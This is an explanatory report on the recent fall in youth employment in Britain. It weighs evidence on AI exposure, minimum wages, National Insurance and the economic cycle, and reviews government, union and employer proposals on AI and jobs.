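The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent research institute, has examined the fall in youth employment in the most detail. In *Why has the NEET rate risen?*, Michael, Waters and Xu (2026) used tax records to calculate that the share of 16- to 24-year-olds in payrolled employment fell from 54.9% in December 2022 to 50.6% in December 2025. The fall is equivalent to 330,000 people, according to an IFS summary.

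The decline among older youths began about two years before the government announced the National Insurance rise, and employers are largely exempt from the tax for under-21s. Michael and colleagues therefore think the rise is unlikely to be the main cause, though it may still have made the decline worse from 2025. Andy King, a former senior official at the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, puts much more of the blame on government policy. In *Labour's tax and wage policies blamed for youth unemployment crisis* (Sledge, 2026), he attributes the rise in youth unemployment to the tax increase together with higher minimum wages, and calls it "self-inflicted".

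Minimum wages for young workers have risen very quickly, but the age groups with the largest increases didn't always lose the most jobs. The table combines the real increases in 2024 and 2025 that Michael and colleagues report.

| Age | Real rise in minimum wage over the two years | Change in share on a payroll, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 16–17 | 33% | −7.3 points |
| 18–21 | 25% for ages 18–20, 12% at 21 | −1.1 points |
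| 22–24 | 12% at 22, 10% for ages 23–24 | −4.8 points |

If minimum wages were the main cause, employment should have fallen more among 18- to 21-year-olds than among those aged 22 to 24. Many firms already pay young staff more than the minimum for their age, which would weaken the effect of minimum wages. Michael and colleagues conclude that the data can't show whether that effect was sizeable, but their central estimates suggest that other structural causes are also involved.

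A weak economy explains some of the fall. Firms find it easier to stop recruiting than to dismiss people, so young people looking for a first job suffer early in a downturn. To estimate how much this matters, Michael and colleagues compared the NEET rate with unemployment among 25- to 64-year-olds. Between 2006 and 2022, each extra percentage point of adult unemployment was associated with a NEET rate about 1.5 points higher. Recent NEET rates are about one point above what that relationship predicts. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, used the same approach and concluded that the economic cycle explains just over half of the rise in the NEET rate among 18- to 24-year-olds since 2019.

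The rest could reflect AI, minimum wages, worse mental health or something else that particularly affects the young. AI is a more plausible explanation for the later part of the decline than for its start. Youth employment began to fall just as ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but only about 12% of firms with ten or more staff used any AI by September 2023, so most could not yet have been replacing trainees with it.

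### How researchers try to isolate AI

Researchers can't observe how many people British firms would have hired without AI, so they compare jobs that AI could affect greatly with jobs that it could affect only a little. They first score each occupation's AI exposure, an estimate of how much of its work AI could do or assist.

Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026), in *Across the Atlantic*, explain the most common method of scoring occupations. Assessors decide whether a language model could at least halve the time each of an occupation's tasks takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average across its tasks. If an occupation has ten tasks, and a chatbot alone could halve the time of four and would need additional software for two more, the score is (4 × 1 + 2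 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.5.

This average gives a task that takes five minutes a week the same weight as one that takes three days. Bagnoli and colleagues also weighted tasks by their share of the working day, and the new scores were very similar, with a correlation of 0.97. A more serious limitation is that the score measures what AI could do, not what any employer uses it for.

The next step is to compare changes before and after late 2022:

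estimated effect = change in exposed jobs − change in less exposed jobs

If junior employment fell by 8% in exposed occupations and 3% in the others, the estimate would be −5 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general fall in demand. The result measures AI's effect only if junior employment would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without AI. It also leaves out any harm that AI does equally to both groups.

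### What the British studies found

Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, used this method to compare British firms as well as occupations. A firm's exposure was the average score of its workers' occupations. Klein Teeselink described the results in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026). Before ChatGPT, firms with high and low exposure followed similar trends in employment, new vacancies and salaries. Afterwards, they gradually diverged, and the more exposed firms hired fewer people, paid less and employed fewer juniors. More and less exposed occupations diverged in the same way.

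The differences appeared almost entirely in high-wage industries and occupations. Recent increases in labour costs are a poor explanation for them, because a higher minimum wage barely affects a consultancy and the National Insurance change adds relatively little to the cost of a well-paid job. In low-wage industries, the exposed and less exposed groups continued to move together, so AI is a poor explanation for the losses in shops and restaurants.

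Klein Teeselink cautions that firms exposed to AI may have reduced hiring because they didn't know whether they would need the people in a few years, rather than because AI had already taken over the work. In that case, AI would still be responsible for the missing jobs, but the firms would have no savings from it, and they might start recruiting again if the tools turned out worse than expected.

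A separate study by Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey gives an idea of the size of such effects. They analysed hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries and found that advertisements for occupations with many exposed tasks fell by an average of 6.1% after ChatGPT's release, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). They also found that the effect on pay depends on which tasks AI can do, a difference that an ordinary exposure score would miss. If AI takes over the easy parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise and pay tends to rise, but if it automates the difficult parts, more people can do the job and pay falls.

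Michael and colleagues tested the popular idea that AI is destroying graduate jobs in particular. For each quarter since 2006, they compared the NEET rates of graduates and non-graduates who had left education within the past two years. The two rates have long moved together, and when the graduate rate was 15%, the non-graduate rate was typically about 25%. If AI had mainly eliminated graduate jobs, the graduate rate should have risen relative to the non-graduate rate after 2022, but the relationship didn't change.

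This is good evidence against a collapse confined to graduate jobs, but weaker evidence against AI affecting young people generally. Graduates who can't find office work may take jobs that non-graduates would otherwise have had, which would raise both rates. AI could also have reduced graduate jobs while minimum wages reduced non-graduate jobs. The household survey behind the comparison is also small, and included only about 450 young people who were NEET in the last quarter of 2022.

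A year earlier, PwC similarly concluded in its *2025 Youth Employment Index* that AI was unlikely to be the main cause of rising youth unemployment, though it saw early signs of an effect in some sectors. The three British results conflict less than they first appear to, because Klein Teeselink's method can detect a fall in junior posts at well-paying firms that is too small to alter national figures for graduates.

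### Why exposed jobs might have declined anyway

The occupations AI could affect most also tend to suffer when the economy weakens. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes this correlation as a central concern in research on the subject. Software companies and consultancies expanded quickly when borrowing was cheap, then cut recruitment as interest rates rose. A comparison with care homes would therefore show exposed jobs doing worse after 2022 even without ChatGPT.

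That paper also cites Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in highly exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from a peak in spring 2022, at least six months before ChatGPT was released. If AI were mainly replacing junior work, advertisements for junior posts should have fallen further than those for senior posts.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applied today's exposure scores to the American downturns of 2001 and 2008–2009. Young workers in exposed occupations did relatively badly then too, when generative AI could not have been the reason. The pattern alone therefore can't prove that AI is having an effect now, though it doesn't rule one out.

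Researchers could also mistake the effects of outsourcing for those of AI. Work done entirely on a computer, such as bookkeeping or basic programming, is usually exposed to AI and fairly easy to move abroad. In July, the CFOs Deloitte surveyed ranked outsourcing as the third-largest constraint on graduate hiring, after cost control and AI. If a company moves 50 analyst jobs to India, researchers studying exposure to AI may count them as losses to AI.

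Comparing jobs within the same firm removes some of these problems, because a tax rise or a bad year for sales affects the whole company. When Bagnoli and colleagues made this comparison in large firms, early-career employment still fell more in occupations exposed to AI, by similar amounts in the United States and the European Union. They also cite a Finnish study of the whole population that found no clear difference in jobs or wages in the two years after ChatGPT's release. But a within-firm comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of outsourcing, or of a decision to protect experienced staff when money is short.

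Klein Teeselink found that firms more and less exposed to AI followed similar trends before ChatGPT. This supports linking later differences between them to AI, but interest rates were also rising steeply around the time of ChatGPT's release. The British evidence therefore makes it likely that AI has had some effect on junior hiring at high-wage firms, but doesn't establish how large that effect is.

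### Blaming AI, and overlooking it

Companies have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Attributing job losses to new technology makes a chief executive sound forward-looking and worries investors less than blaming falling sales. AI is also a convenient explanation for companies that hired too many people during the pandemic. This may partly explain why British firms that expected to shrink in 2025 also expected AI to remove more jobs.

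Other employers have reasons to leave AI out when they explain weak hiring. A retailer campaigning for lower taxes will naturally emphasise National Insurance, and a company that relies on its staff to make new software work may not want to tell them that the software threatens their jobs. Employers' stated reasons are therefore unreliable, and can either overstate or understate AI's role.

AI's effect can also go unnoticed when firms shrink by not replacing staff who leave. HRreview's *AI leaves UK ‘with fewer jobs than it creates’ as hiring slows* reports research suggesting that many employers are doing this. Redundancy statistics don't count the unfilled posts, and vacancy statistics show a fall in recruitment without showing whether AI or wage costs caused it.

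The labour market is so flat that AI cuts of less than half a percent of staff a year could be enough to turn slight growth in national employment into a slight decline. The Decision Maker Panel's forecast implies that AI will remove about 87,000 jobs a year if the cuts are spread evenly over time, which is close to the recent payroll fall of 90,000. The forecast doesn't explain that fall, because it covers a mostly later period and only some employers.

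AI and labour costs often work together to reduce employment. For example, a tool might cost £26,000 a year and do the work of one full-time employee on the minimum wage. In April 2025, wage and tax increases raised the cost of that employee from £24,131 to £26,631, which made the tool worth buying. The company would have kept the post if either the tool or the increases had been absent, so a survey that makes employers choose between AI and government policy as the reason for the cut will give a misleading answer.

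### Will junior hiring recover?

Marco Amitrano, PwC's UK chief executive, said in October 2026 that he saw no valid basis for claims that AI will lead firms to recruit fewer young people. Harris-Davison reports that he blamed economic instability and low investment for the flat hiring of the past year or two, and expected recruitment to rise again. Professional services firms have less work for new recruits when clients postpone projects, so on this account hiring should recover when clients start to spend.

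PwC took on about 1,300 entry-level recruits in 2026, roughly as many as the year before. That is some evidence against a collapse, but AI could still have held back recruitment that would otherwise have grown. Amitrano's view also conflicts with the July survey, in which far more CFOs expected AI to reduce their graduate hiring than to increase it. Those CFOs might change their minds if sales picked up, since AI's effect on recruitment depends partly on how much work a company has.

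An economic recovery would help distinguish between these explanations. If weak demand was the main problem, junior recruitment in consultancy, software and finance should pick up along with hiring elsewhere. If restaurants and builders start recruiting again but those three industries don't take on more juniors, AI would be a much more likely cause, though researchers would still have to check whether the junior jobs had moved abroad.

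## What government, unions and employers propose

Most proposals for dealing with AI job losses in Britain would help people who already have a job. British firms expect to cut headcount mainly by recruiting less, so many of those who lose out will be job seekers. Making it cheaper for firms to recruit would help them most directly, but the government's main new spending on AI and jobs announced in October 2026 was £10 million a year for research.

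### The government's promise

On 12 October 2026, two days before Deloitte published its survey, AI minister Kanishka Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Narayan (2026) declined to promise that the government could stop change, but pledged to "never leave working people to bear the cost of this change". The speech compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without enforcement. The comparison implies that the pledge to workers also needs an institution to carry it out.

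The measures announced with the speech did not address jobs. The first four listed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) are stronger cyber defences, possible rules on reporting serious AI incidents, preparation for incidents involving autonomous AI agents, and tests of the latest models.

On 24 October, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced part of the coming Budget. It included £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs and industry and how Britain should prepare (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (Koopman, 2026) puts the whole package at more than £600 million. About £415 million of that was for biosecurity, cyber defence and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

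The £10 million is a substantial research budget, although it comes to £115 for each of the 87,000 jobs a year that the Decision Maker Panel's forecast implies. There is a good case for finding out who is losing work before spending billions on them, especially as employers have so far predicted many more AI job cuts than they have reported. But research alone can't fulfil Narayan's promise, because whatever it finds, it won't by itself help a school leaver who can't find a first job in 2027.

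An earlier package may do more for that school leaver. HM Treasury's *Chancellor backs young people into work by supporting jobs* (2026), published on 28 September, announced help for people to get into work, education and training. The package isn't specifically a response to AI. That is an advantage in one respect, because officials can help every young jobseeker without first separating AI's effect on youth employment from that of minimum wages or a weak economy, which economists can't yet do.

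### Monitoring AI's effect on jobs

The British Chambers of Commerce (BCC) wants the government to set up an AI Labour Market Observatory to track AI's effect on jobs. A cross-government Future of Work Unit already has much the same task, as Narayan pointed out in response to the BCC's research. An observatory would therefore have to add something, perhaps regular results published independently of the ministers who encourage firms to adopt AI.

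It would also need better data than surveys provide, because it would have to estimate how many people firms would normally have recruited. ONS has built a Linked Employer-Employee Dataset that could help, because it connects data on firms with data on their employees.

Suppose firms that use AI once recruited ten people under 25 a year for every 100 staff, and now recruit seven. If similar firms without AI went from ten to nine, the estimated effect of AI would be two fewer young recruits a year per 100 staff. This method would count people who were never hired, but firms that adopt AI may differ from the others in other ways, which is also a weakness of comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI.

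Better measurement will take time, as the ONS aims to identify its priorities for measuring AI by March 2027, halfway through the year that Deloitte's CFOs were forecasting. An observatory will also help only if ministers act on its findings. They could make it more useful by deciding in advance what they would do if, for example, AI-using firms cut youth recruitment by a fifth.

### Retraining

Multiverse, which sells training, blames wasted AI spending on firms that buy tools without teaching staff to use them, as The Straits Times reported alongside the Deloitte survey. A survey from the recruitment company Hays is consistent with this, though Hays also has an interest in the market for skills. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of UK employers plan big AI spend* that 48% of UK employers planned large spending on AI and 35% planned to train their staff in it. If both percentages cover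 the same employers, at least 13% of employers, or more than a quarter of the heavy spenders, planned no training, though some may have trained their staff already.

The official figures are less gloomy. Around 40% of medium-sized and large businesses told the ONS in June 2026 that they were training or retraining staff in AI skills, about four times the share that were automating or replacing roles. Among firms that named a lack of expertise as a barrier to AI, 62% were training staff, compared with 26% of firms that reported no barriers. Firms that know they have a skills problem therefore often try to fix it, and Multiverse's complaint better fits firms that do not report one, although some of these may use AI too little to need much training.

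Only 11% of businesses with ten or more employees said that more than half of their workforce had received AI-related training. The ONS doesn't distinguish a one-hour session on writing prompts from a year-long course that retrains a clerk as a data analyst, though only the course is likely to help much if the clerk's job disappears.

The government has favoured training on a very large scale. Narayan told the BCC that it was helping 10 million people build practical AI skills. Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026) reports a separately announced fund to train businesses and help them adopt AI. Even if the whole £200 million went towards the 10 million people, it would come to £20 each, which could pay for a short online course but not for learning a new occupation.

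Unions will also have public money for training again. The TUC (2026), the federation that represents most British unions, welcomed Healey's decision in September to restore the Union Learning Fund, which supports workplace learning. The previous Conservative government had scrapped it. The fund covers skills in general, so it could help a bookkeeper prepare for different work as well as learn to use AI. It offers little to people without a job, however, because the learning it supports is tied to the workplace.

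Employers' groups want more public support for firms' training. The BCC proposes using the Growth and Skills Levy to subsidise courses in AI literacy. The levy takes 0.5% of an employer's annual wage bill above £3 million, so a firm that pays 10,000 people an average of £40,000 contributes about £2 million. The proposal needs no new tax, but the levy also pays for apprenticeships. If a company spends its share on teaching office workers to use a chatbot, it has less left for apprentices, and those who miss out may be the people AI has made harder to employ.

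Another idea is a Skills Tax Credit, which would reduce a company's tax bill when it trains staff. *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion* (Woollacott, 2026) reports researchers' case for the credit. The £80 billion is an estimate of economic gain, not of jobs saved, and a company can become more productive while employing fewer people.

The cost of a training tax credit depends on how much training firms would have paid for anyway. Suppose they spend £1 billion a year on AI training, and a 20% credit persuades them to spend £1.1 billion. The government would give up £220 million in tax to get £100 million of extra training. A credit only for spending above a firm's previous level would cost far less, but companies that already train a lot would object that it rewards rivals that have done less.

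Training may also make job cuts easier. Once accounts clerks trust an AI tool enough to stop rechecking its work, the firm can do without some of them. In the BCC's own survey, a minority of the smaller firms investing in AI training expected to cut staff within a year. Training can still be worthwhile, because more productive firms may win more business and training probably improves a clerk's chances of finding another job. But subsidised AI training is mainly a productivity policy, and its supporters shouldn't assume that it will protect jobs.

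The BCC has called for tax credits or grants for firms that invest in AI, and in December it asked for more help for smaller firms facing financial, technical and workforce barriers, according to Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). In support, it cites evidence that AI saves staff time, but a firm with flat sales may treat the saved time as a reason not to replace the next person who leaves.

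### Consultation before firms introduce AI

Unions want employers to involve staff before they introduce AI. In September 2026 the TUC's annual Congress unanimously passed a motion calling for "a just transition through worker voice", according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU Tech / UTAW* (2026). The Communication Workers Union (CWU) also moved the only motion on AI at the Labour Party's conference, where it launched an inquiry based on the experience of members who build and use the technology. In the inquiry, the union warns of AI making work worse and proposes more detailed measures. None of this binds employers or the government, but unions have some influence in the governing Labour Party, which they helped to found.

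In November TUC Cymru, the TUC's Welsh arm, made a similar demand in a report that followed a workshop with 20 union representatives. *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces* (Shipton, 2026) summarises TUC Cymru's complaint that employers often leave workers out of discussions about AI. The representatives can describe how this happens, but 20 people are too few to establish how common it is.

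Aegis the Union is already trying to get agreements from individual employers. It represents workers in finance, where employers are unusually likely to expect job cuts from AI. Its *AI Starts with Workers* sets out a plan to survey members in July and August and approach employers between August and December. The union asks companies that already recognise it to engage with it on AI, and promises to campaign nationally for legislation. It says it isn't opposed to innovation and accepts that AI could remove repetitive tasks.

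Required consultation about new technology would start much earlier than the consultation that redundancy law requires, and it would also apply when a firm shrinks only through attrition. Staff could ask what will happen to vacancies before the employer installs the software, while managers can still change the plan. In the accounts department, they might accept the tool if the firm fills two of the four vacancies with trainees.

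Employers may object to the delay. If the tool saves four posts that each cost £50,000 a year, three months of talks cost the firm up to £50,000 in lost savings. But staff know which invoices the software is likely to get wrong, and an employer that ignores them may buy something that doesn't work. The TUC's *Worker-centred technology* makes this argument, attributing the success of new technology partly to how employers introduce it. Multiverse takes a similar view, that firms waste money when they neglect what their staff can do.

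It is less clear that consultation would help people looking for work. Union representatives answer to existing members, who will usually prefer an unfilled vacancy to a colleague's dismissal. An agreement that rules out compulsory redundancies could protect everyone in the department but make it harder for outsiders to get jobs there. Unions could instead demand a minimum number of trainees, and they have a long-term reason to, because a workplace without recruits eventually has no union members. But many private firms have no recognised union to make that demand.

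### Making recruitment cheaper

*Human by Design* (November 2026), a report from the standards body BSI, says businesses appear to be using AI to make cuts or freeze recruitment. It warns that they will still need people who have built up skills and moved through the ranks. The warning alone may not change much, because each company has an incentive to let others train beginners and then hire those workers once they have experience, which is an argument for making beginners cheaper to employ.

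The CBI, a business lobby group, asked the government to raise the pay threshold at which employers start paying National Insurance. Its *Autumn Budget analysis 2026* (2026) gives the purpose as supporting entry-level jobs. If the threshold went from £5,000 back to £9,100, its level before April 2025, an employer would save 15% of £4,100, or £615 a year, on each employee earning more than £9,100.

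In an earlier example, a company replaced a minimum-wage employee who cost £26,631 with a £26,000 tool. A £615 saving would reduce the employee's cost to £26,016, £16 more than the tool. For a graduate on £35,000, the saving is only 1.6% of employment costs. The change would therefore help low-paid jobs in shops and restaurants most, although AI is a poor explanation for weak hiring there. It would do least for junior professional jobs, where the evidence of an AI effect is strongest.

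It could also cost the government up to £18.6 billion a year, based on about 30.2 million employees on payrolls. The actual cost would be lower, because some people earn too little for their employers to benefit in full, and many employers of under-21s and some very small firms already pay little or none of the tax. Most of the money would go to jobs that would exist without it. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), published on 28 October, rejected broad-based tax rises and emphasised help with energy costs, but avoiding tax rises does not lower the existing cost of hiring.

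A discount only for new recruits would be much cheaper. Giving employers £615 for each of 200,000 recruits aged 21 to 24 would cost the government £123 million. Some employers would claim it for people they were going to hire anyway, and others might choose a 24-year-old over an equally good applicant of 25. The sum is also probably too small to change many decisions about graduate jobs, so the government would have to offer several times as much for those. But employers would have to hire someone to claim the discount, whereas they can claim a training subsidy while their workforce shrinks.
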